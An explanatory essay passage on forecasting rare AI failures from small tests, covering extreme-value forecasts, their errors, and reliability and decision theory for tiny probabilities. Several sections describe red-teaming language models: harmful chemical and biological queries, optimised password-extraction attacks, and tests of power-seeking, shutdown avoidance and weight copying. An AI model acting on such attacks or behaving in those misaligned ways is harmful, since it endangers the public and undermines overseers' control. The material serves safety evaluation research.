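For example, suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. Going from one in 100 to one in 1,000 shrinks the exponent from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. The next two tenfold steps shrink it by the same factor, to 2.67 and then 1.78, so the forecast is 0.2% for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000. (The misprinted formula would give 98.6% at one in 100, where the test result was 10⁻⁶.) If the line holds across the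 riskiest 1% of queries, the elicitation probabilities of 100,000 queries add up to about 0.1, so the aggregate risk is about 10%, six times the risk from the worst query alone.

The forecast is sensitive to the highest test scores. The table keeps the one-in-100 value at 10⁻⁶ and changes only the one-in-1,000 value.

| One-in-1,000 value | Forecast at 1 in 10,000 | At 1 in 100,000 | At 1 in a billion |
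|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.2% | 1.7% | 45% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.08% | 0.6% | 26% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.007% | 0.03% | 2% |

Halving the measured value from 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ makes the forecast at one in 100,000 nearly three times smaller. The behaviour frequency changes much more. The forecast share of queries with an elicitation probability above 50% falls from one in 2.4 billion to one in 97 billion. The measured value can easily be off by a factor of two by chance. In this example, about two thirds of tests of 1,000 queries would have a highest value between a third and eleven times the true one-in-1,000 value. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

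The argument for a Gumbel tail relies partly on an analogy. Training losses of language models tend to fall as a power of the computation used, and Jones and colleagues suggest that trying more queries is a similar kind of search. Many distributions have Gumbel tails, but extreme value theory allows two other types, so the evidence for the method has to come from experiments.

### How close the forecasts came

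In the main experiment, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that doesn't refuse harmful requests wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. The researchers measured how Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model of each responded. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the test scores, an approach they call the log-normal method.

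The table shows the average error in powers of ten, with the equivalent factor in brackets.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 (50) | 2.4 (250) |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 (6) | 3.7 (5,000) |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 (20) | 2.5 (300) |

The Gumbel-tail forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. Since the average error across all forecasts was 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average.

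Jones and colleagues also report that 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten. The 72% figure includes forecasts from much smaller tests. The typical error fell from a factor of about 100 with 100 test queries to about 20 with 1,000. With more data, the log-normal method's forecasts of worst-query risk barely improved, and its forecasts of behaviour frequency got worse. The method fits the bulk of the scores, so extra queries do little to correct its estimate of the tail.

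The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Jones and colleagues consider a method unbiased if it underestimates 50% of the time. But even using the exact $Q(n)$ would underestimate the worst of $n$ queries 63% of the time, because that is the chance that at least one query exceeds a level that each has a one-in-$n$ chance of exceeding. The Gumbel-tail method therefore tends to overestimate risk, which is less harmful in a safety test than underestimating it. Schwarzer and Niekum attribute the overestimates to random variation in the top ten scores, which makes the fitted line too steep on average.

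The forecasts can also guide red-teaming, in which developers search for queries that break a model. The researchers used them to predict whether spending a fixed budget on many queries from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one would produce a riskier query. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common answer. When the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, they were right 79% of the time.

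### What stood in for harm

Most of these results concern the probability of one fixed sentence per question, such as a particular description of how to make a poisonous gas. That probability can be calculated without sampling, but it leaves out every other way of giving the same information, so it can be far lower than the real chance of a harmful answer. To measure behaviour frequency, Jones and colleagues used the probability of the sentence's key word given the words before it. This probability is larger, but it measures the risk from an attacker who can write the start of the model's reply.

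In a smaller experiment that came closer to real use, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained the key word anywhere. Forecasts of the worst-query risk were off by a factor of only about 1.5. However, with 100 replies the smallest nonzero elicitation probability they could measure was 1%, so the forecasts covered a narrow range. The deployments also had at most 10,000 queries. A reply can contain the key word without being useful, for instance in a safety warning.

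They also tested forecasts of misaligned actions, using multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's own weights elsewhere. They varied the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. The forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. On questions where no test prompt had pushed that probability above 50%, which is when a developer would need a forecast, the average errors were larger and closer together, at 14 and 18 points.

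Jones and colleagues checked the line only for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test. They expect it to extend to billions of queries, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion would require it to stay straight over a millionfold increase.

### A kind of query missing from the test

Suppose that one query in 10,000 uses a trick that the model handles badly. A test of 1,000 queries will miss the trick about 90% of the time, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten such queries. When the test misses the trick, the line describes only ordinary queries. A better way of drawing the line won't help if the scores of ordinary queries carry little information about the trick.

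Schwarzer and Niekum separate this problem from two other sources of error. One is random variation in the top test scores, which affects every model in the same way apart from scale. The other is a tail that isn't exponential on the $\psi$ scale. A heavier tail makes the forecast too low, and a lighter one makes it too high.

They tested the forecasts on real user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The risk was the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. For each of eleven models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, forecasts from 44 prompts were too low at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size with the largest shortfall for each model, the median shortfall ranged from a factor of 5 to 246, with no clear trend as models grew. These are worst cases from very small tests. In a separate analysis of the smallest Qwen3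 model, with deployments ten times the size of the test, the average forecast was too low from 1,000 prompts, slightly too high from 5,000 and clearly too high from 25,000. A developer therefore can't correct the forecasts with a fixed safety margin.

Users may also send different queries from those in the test. In one experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts only from the mildest family and the deployment prompts from the others. The typical error in forecasting the worst case rose from a factor of about 60 to about 5,000, and the forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases. They also proved that the test and deployment distributions can be almost identical by common measures of distance yet differ by any chosen amount far enough into the tail.

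Angell and colleagues reliably forecast the worst case from their own estimates of risk per query, but under much easier conditions. They randomly assigned 30% of their reworded harmful requests to the test and 70% to the deployment. Nearly every original request therefore had rewordings in both groups, and the deployment was little more than twice the size of the test.

Jones and colleagues didn't study cases where deployment queries differ from test queries. They suggest drawing test queries from past traffic or a small trial release, which should work for accidental failures. This is less convincing for deliberate misuse, because attackers change their queries when the old ones stop working.

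### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small "test" and a large "deployment", use the test to forecast the highest scores in the deployment, and adjust the model to reduce the error. A safeguard blocks adjustments that would improve the forecast by raising a query's risk.

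Their main experiment deliberately includes a rare kind of query that small tests usually miss. A small Qwen3 model's instructions contain a secret password and an order never to reveal it. Most of the prompts are moderately clever attempts to extract the password, but 0.32% end in text that a search program optimised to break the model. A test of 44 prompts contains none of these about 87% of the time, while a deployment of 891 usually contains at least one.

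On passwords not used in training, the forecast's squared error (measured in powers of ten) fell about 60-fold, and its typical error fell from a factor of nearly 60 to less than 2. Ordinary safety training, which only lowers the probability of a leak, reduced the squared error less than sixfold. But both kinds of training lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, and at that level, whether a forecast is off by a factor of 2 or 1,000 makes no practical difference.

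A gentler version of the training, which improves the forecast while changing the model as little as possible, is more informative. It reduced the highest leak probability by only 2.6 orders of magnitude. The squared error fell by a factor of 4.4 on a harder version of the password task and 3.2 on the toxic WildChat prompts, which roughly halves the typical error in orders of magnitude. For one password, the typical error fell from 5.3 orders of magnitude to 2.6, which is still a factor of about 400.

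In a second setting, an agent had to cross a grid that, in rare layouts, was full of traps. The new training cut the squared error 14-fold, about as much as training the agent to do its task better. After a further correction fitted to the training data, the new training cut the error 52-fold, compared with 26-fold for training on the task.

Schwarzer and Niekum document several ways in which this training can go wrong:

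- In early runs without the safeguard, the forecast improved but the highest leak probability rose from about 11% to over 50%. The model had become more predictable by becoming more dangerous.
- In the first runs on WildChat prompts, the models' replies collapsed, mostly into strings of asterisks. A penalty was supposed to keep the models close to their original behaviour, but it applied to the token that opens the model's private reasoning, and the damage was in the reply.
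- The risk score covers only the first token of a reply, so a model could lower it by leaking the password later. The researchers sampled 8,064 longer replies to check. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained model in none, which by the rule of three puts its leak rate on such prompts below about 0.04%.

The method also requires risk scores for deployment-sized sets of queries during training, which small tests are meant to make unnecessary. It would therefore be most useful to a developer who needs many forecasts for similar tasks. The largest model trained had 8 billion parameters.

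### Where to spend repeated samples

Measuring elicitation probabilities by sampling requires many replies to each query. If a query produces a failure 2% of the time, there is a 90% chance of seeing no failures in five replies and a 95% chance of seeing at least one in 150.

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, sampled five replies to each of 5,694 safety-test prompts, then 150 new replies to each. For the model Qwen 2.5 7B, the overall share of unsafe replies was nearly the same in both samples (7.50% and 7.54%), but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe reply rose from 771 to 1,554. A few replies per prompt are therefore enough to estimate an average failure rate, but not to identify which prompts can cause a failure.

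The researchers then tested ways to choose which apparently safe prompts to sample further. They trained a classifier on the five-reply results to predict failures from a prompt's wording and meaning, then used it to rank the 4,923 prompts that had produced no failures in five replies. The top tenth of the ranking contained 25.4% of the 790 prompts that later failed, compared with the 10% expected from a random choice. For a second model, Gemma 3n E4B, it contained 18.7%. Developers could also skip the classifier and rank prompts by their average similarity to the five most similar prompts that had already failed, which did nearly as well, with 24.0% and 16.8%.

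Some of these hidden failures may be false alarms by the automated judge, which agreed with a human on 80% of 200 replies. One false alarm per 1,000 safe replies would flag 14% of perfectly safe prompts at least once in 150 replies. The share of apparently safe prompts that failed was 16% for Qwen but only 3.8% for Gemma.

Similar rankings might reduce the amount of sampling the Gumbel-tail method needs. The method uses only the ten highest elicitation probabilities, and Jones and colleagues suggest that testers stop sampling early from queries that are unlikely to rank in the top ten. But about three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures were outside the top tenth of the ranking. If a tester sampled only the top tenth and missed some of the riskiest queries, the fitted line would start too low, and the forecast could be too low as well.

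## When can a decision depend on a tail probability?

The decision whether to carry an umbrella is a simple case of a more general rule. Suppose a precaution costs $C$ and prevents a loss $L$ that would otherwise happen with probability $p$. Going without it has an expected loss of $pL$, so the precaution is worth buying when

$$p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

Under what weather forecasters call the cost-loss rule, someone whose precaution costs a tenth of the possible loss should act when the forecast probability exceeds 10% (Palmer and Richardson, *Decisions, decisions…!*, 2014).

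If a $1,000 inspection would prevent a $10 million accident, it is worth paying for when the probability of the accident exceeds one in 10,000. An engineer who estimates the risk at one in a million when it is really one in 100,000 is still right to skip the inspection. But if the estimate is one in 20,000 and the true risk is one in 2,000, the same tenfold error leads to the wrong choice. Skipping the inspection then has an expected loss of $5,000, which is $4,000 more than the inspection costs. Small errors near the one in 10,000 threshold can also reverse the decision, but they cost little on average because the two options have nearly equal expected costs there.

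A warning system has to pass a similar test. In *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, Stephenson (2025) compares acting on warnings with never acting. If the event has base rate $s$ and $r = C/L$, warnings reduce the expected loss only when

$$\frac{H}{F} > \frac{r}{1-r}\cdot\frac{1-s}{s},$$

where $H$ is the share of events that the system warns about and $F$ is the share of harmless cases in which it gives a false alarm. This is the cost-loss rule again, because it means that the share of warnings followed by an event must exceed $C/L$. For a one-in-a-million event and a threshold of one in a thousand, a warning must be about 1,000 times as likely before an event as in a harmless case. Such a system is worth using even if 99.8% of its warnings are false alarms.

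People who can't afford one very large loss should act at a lower probability than the rule gives. In Stephenson's example of a month of daily forecasts, the expected loss is lowest when the system gives false alarms on 8% of harmless days and catches about half of the events. Minimising a high quantile of the month's total loss instead means accepting false alarms on 23% of harmless days to catch about three quarters of the events.

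### Model error as a floor

All this assumes that $p$ is the probability of the loss. A model's output is the probability of the loss if the model is right. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) express the difference with a standard identity. Let $X$ be the catastrophe and $A$ the statement that the reasoning behind the estimate is sound. Then

$$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X \mid A) + P(\neg A)\,P(X \mid \neg A).$$

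Suppose a model gives a probability of 10⁻⁹, there is a one-in-1,000 chance that it is badly wrong, and the risk in that case is 10⁻³. The total is

$$0.999 \times 10^{-9} + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 1.001 \times 10^{-6}.$$

This is a thousand times the model's figure, and 99.9% of it comes from the chance of model error. A model that gave 10⁻¹² instead would leave the total almost unchanged, unless it was also less likely to be wrong. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this point to a physicist's remark that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, was below 10⁻⁴⁰. No chain of human reasoning is reliable enough to support a number that small.

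A one-in-1,000 chance of serious error is not a pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They divide possible errors into errors of theory, model and calculation. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test involved a model error. The designers understood the theory but left a lithium-7 reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Calculation errors can be just as large, as with the misprinted sign in the formula for forecasting chatbot failures.

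$P(X \mid \neg A)$ is itself a guess. In the example, raising it from 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹ raises the total to 10⁻⁴, and lowering it to 10⁻⁵ lowers the total to about 10⁻⁸. Ord and colleagues agree that this is the hardest term to estimate, but argue that even crude values are enough to change how we should treat the original figure. The total stays below 2 × 10⁻⁹ only if the risk given a faulty model is below one in a million. Anyone who relies on the 10⁻⁹ figure therefore needs a separate reason to think that the event is almost impossible even if the model is wrong.

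This reply seems right, but it supports only a limited conclusion. The identity shows that the evidence doesn't justify 10⁻⁹, while the replacement figure of 10⁻⁶ is only as reliable as the two guesses used to calculate it. A faulty argument can also have a true conclusion. A safety analysis for an earlier collider put one risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. After the collider had been running for five years, two researchers found a flaw in the reasoning, and their corrected analysis gave a limit below 10⁻¹² per year.

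Ord and colleagues also consider the objection that uncertainty could just as well lower the risk. It could for an estimate near 50%, but almost any alternative to 10⁻⁹ is higher. The argument doesn't rule out all small probabilities. People can calculate the odds of winning a lottery because they know how the draw works and can check it in many ways. Independent arguments can also support a small probability. If two arguments each have a one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million.

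Independence is hard to achieve with learned models, because networks trained on the same data can have the same gap. For example, all five copies of the weather model trained without strong tropical storms underestimated Hurricane Lee.

### Failure rates too low to test

Rules for civil aircraft require fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour. This is reasonable, since at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has roughly a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years. But two papers from 1993 showed that testing alone cannot demonstrate that complex software meets the requirement.

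In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight. It fails about once in 10¹⁰ hours, so a test would run for 1.14 million years on average before the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten this to 114 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask what a period without failures should lead someone to expect. If the observer starts with no useful knowledge of the failure rate, the probability that software that has run for $t_0$ hours without failing will run for another $t$ hours is

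$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

After a system runs for 1,000 hours without a failure, it has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one and a 0.1% chance of running another million. It would need to run for 10⁹ hours without a failure to have a 50% chance of surviving the next 10⁹.

Developers can't avoid this by extrapolating from the bugs they have already fixed. For one program in Butler and Finelli's paper, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years. The bugs that cause failures most often tend to appear first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it reduces the failure probability by less.

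The limit is less strict for software that is seldom used but quick to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a day could meet the same requirement with 1.32 years of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini note that faster computers have made very large simulated tests feasible. The main doubts are then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct. They also reject a single numerical limit for all software, because the limit depends on what evidence engineers can collect about a particular system.

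### What other evidence can add

Evidence from before a test can shorten it. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) combine road tests of driverless cars with earlier evidence, such as checks of a simple backup system that stops the car. The assessor states only a confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate is at or below some ambitious goal $\varepsilon$. The method then considers every set of prior beliefs consistent with that statement and uses the one that leads to the least confidence after the test. If no failures occur, their result implies that 95% confidence in a failure rate below $p$ takes about

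$$n = \frac{\ln 19 - \ln\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}}{p - \varepsilon}$$

miles. Let $p$ be the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and $\varepsilon$ a hundredth of that. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence in the goal needs 69 million miles without a death, compared with 275 million by the rule of three. One who starts with 50% confidence needs 273 million, and one who starts with 10% needs 476 million.

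For a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the assessor with 90% confidence would still need about 86,000 years of testing. At that level nearly all the confidence has to come from other evidence, which has limits of its own:

- **Redundancy.** Two programs that each fail on one input in 10,000 would fail together once in 100 million inputs if their failures were independent. But some inputs are harder than others. If all failures occur on the hardest 1% of inputs, where each program fails 1% of the time, both fail together on one input in a million, even if their failures on those inputs are independent.
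- **A good track record.** Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, an observer with no other knowledge should still give the next project a one-in-12 chance of falling short.
- **Proof.** A proof can contain mistakes, and it applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may leave out something important.

Checks and proofs can still justify strong claims about simple software. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, treats them as evidence that a program has no faults. If there is a 99% chance that it has none, there is at least a 99% chance that it never fails, however long it runs. This reasoning suits a small shutdown program much better than a language model, because nobody can write down the correct reply to every input a language model could receive.

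*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns that small doubts about individual claims can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If a safety argument needs 20 independent claims to be true and each has a 99% chance, the chance that all 20 are true is 82%. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines logs that record a car's failures without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers. It finds that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

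It is often better to design the system so that no single part needs an extremely low failure rate. When Littlewood and Strigini wrote their first paper, engineers working under British nuclear guidelines could never assume that safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands. The rest of the protection had to come from separate safety mechanisms.

### Probability and size

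The cost-loss rule also requires a value for $L$, which is hard to choose when one disaster can be a thousand times larger than another. This problem is central to a long dispute between the risk analyst Nassim Taleb and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose tournaments identified the superforecasters.

In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, Taleb (2019) distinguishes the probability of passing a threshold from the expected loss beyond it. Let $P_K$ be the probability that a loss exceeds $K$. If the tail beyond $K$ falls as a power, so that $P_x$ is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$, the expected loss from events above $K$ is

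$$K P_K + \int_K^\infty P_x\,dx = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha - 1}\,K P_K.$$

Suppose there is a 1% chance of a war that kills more than a million people. Multiplying the probability by the threshold gives 10,000 expected deaths, but the true figure depends on the tail index $\alpha = 1/\xi$, where $\xi$ is the shape parameter. If $\alpha$ is 1.15, a value Taleb uses as an illustration, expected deaths are about 77,000. If $\alpha$ is 1 or less, the expected number is infinite. Real death tolls are limited by the world's population, which makes the expected number finite, but its value then depends mostly on that limit.

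*On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) uses the Covid-19 pandemic to argue that single-number forecasts are inadequate for fat-tailed risks. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) replies that its authors' forecasting programme was meant to help intelligence analysts, not to describe extreme tails. The organisers chose questions about events they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. On more than 400 such questions, the programme's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of the control group and competing teams.

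Tetlock and colleagues also argue that precaution depends on probabilities even when nobody states them. Taleb and colleagues accept that some risk claims are frivolous, and rejecting those claims requires a judgement about how likely they are. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) also argues that when a choice is unavoidable, doing nothing is one of the options, so people have to work with rough expert probabilities. But Tetlock and colleagues concede that the benefit of their methods may fall towards zero as events become rarer, and that nobody has tested how rare events must be for this to happen.

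Tetlock and colleagues asked what a prudent president would have done if the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 had risen from 1% to 10%. In their reply, *The Probability Conflation*, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) ask for proof that better probabilities help decision makers. They doubt that raising the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would matter in practice. By the cost-loss rule, each revision matters only if $C/L$ lies between the old and new probabilities. Far more precautions have a $C/L$ between 1% and 10% than between 15% and 17%, so the two examples are both persuasive and consistent with each other.

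Taleb and colleagues also prove that a small uncertainty in a probability can correspond to an unlimited uncertainty in the size of the event with that probability. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, for instance, the loss exceeded with a probability of 0.1% is 100 times the loss exceeded with a probability of 1%. This matters a great deal to an insurer deciding how much money to hold, but much less to an engineer who needs to know the chance that a flood will pass the top of a particular dam, if the damage is about the same however far the water rises.

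Taleb's side seems right that skill at yes-or-no forecasts is no evidence of skill at forecasting how large an event will be. The experiments with language models support this, since more capable models gave better probabilities of passing a threshold but sometimes far worse forecasts of how large an epidemic would become. Tetlock's side also seems right that a decision maker still needs the probability. For a fat-tailed risk, $L$ in the cost-loss rule should be the average loss beyond the threshold, and the estimate should include the range of plausible values for $\alpha$.

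### Four ways to use a small probability

The evidence a decision maker needs depends on what the number is for.

| Use | Evidence needed | When to use a range | Action that works across the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking cases | Past events were concentrated among the cases ranked highest | Cases near the cut-off have overlapping estimates | Treat those cases alike |
| Allocating tests | A useful ranking, plus random tests of low-ranked cases | The estimates determine each group's share of the tests | Give every group some tests |
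| Setting an upper bound | About $3/b$ representative trials without a failure for a bound of $b$, or an estimate that covers every known route to failure, plus an allowance for model error | The allowance for model error is uncertain | Add a safeguard if the top of the range is above $C/L$ |
| Relying on the absolute number | Many forecasts of about that size, checked against dozens of events, and evidence about severity | The plausible values lie on both sides of $C/L$, or the number sets a price | Choose the option that is never much worse than the best one |

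Ranking needs the least evidence because only the order of the probabilities has to be right. But a low rank does not prove safety. In the repeated-sampling study, most of the hidden failures were outside the top tenth of the ranking.

A developer with 1,000 tests might therefore spend 800 on the highest-ranked cases and 200 on a random sample of the rest. If the ranking is poor, the 800 tests find fewer failures than they could have. The other 200 don't depend on the ranking, but they are a weak check. If none fails, the failure rate among the low-ranked cases could still be as high as 1.5%.

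An upper bound can settle a decision without a precise estimate. If the threshold for action is one in 10,000 and a sound upper bound is one in 100,000, the decision is the same whether the true probability is one in a million or one in a billion. But the bound has to apply to the cases that will occur in use. An importance-sampling estimate with small error bars is not a bound if the sampler may have missed a way the system can fail.

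The absolute probability matters most when someone has to price insurance, compare unrelated risks or choose between precautions that differ greatly in cost. If the decision maker can justify a weight for each probability in the range, the expected loss depends only on their weighted average, which is usually close to the top of the range. If nobody can justify the weights, comparing the options at both ends of the range is better.

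Suppose a failure would cost $1 billion and its probability is between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁴. A monitor costs $500 and prevents 95% of failures, while a complete redesign costs $50,000 and prevents all of them. The table shows the expected total cost of each option.

| Option | If the probability is 10⁻⁷ | If the probability is 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $100 | $100,000 |
| Add the monitor | $505 | $5,500 |
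| Redesign | $50,000 | $50,000 |

The monitor is the sensible choice because it costs at most $405 more than the best option anywhere in the range. Doing nothing could cost $94,500 more than the monitor. A narrower estimate would be worth paying for only if it cost less than the few hundred dollars it could save.

A developer can also limit possible losses while collecting better evidence. Salako and Muhammad describe a method by Bishop and colleagues for releasing driverless cars in stages, in which each period of safe driving supports a prediction about a limited period ahead. A small first release keeps the total risk low while the failure rate is most uncertain, and the fleet grows only as evidence accumulates. This works for failures that happen one at a time, but it offers little protection if the first failure could be a catastrophe.
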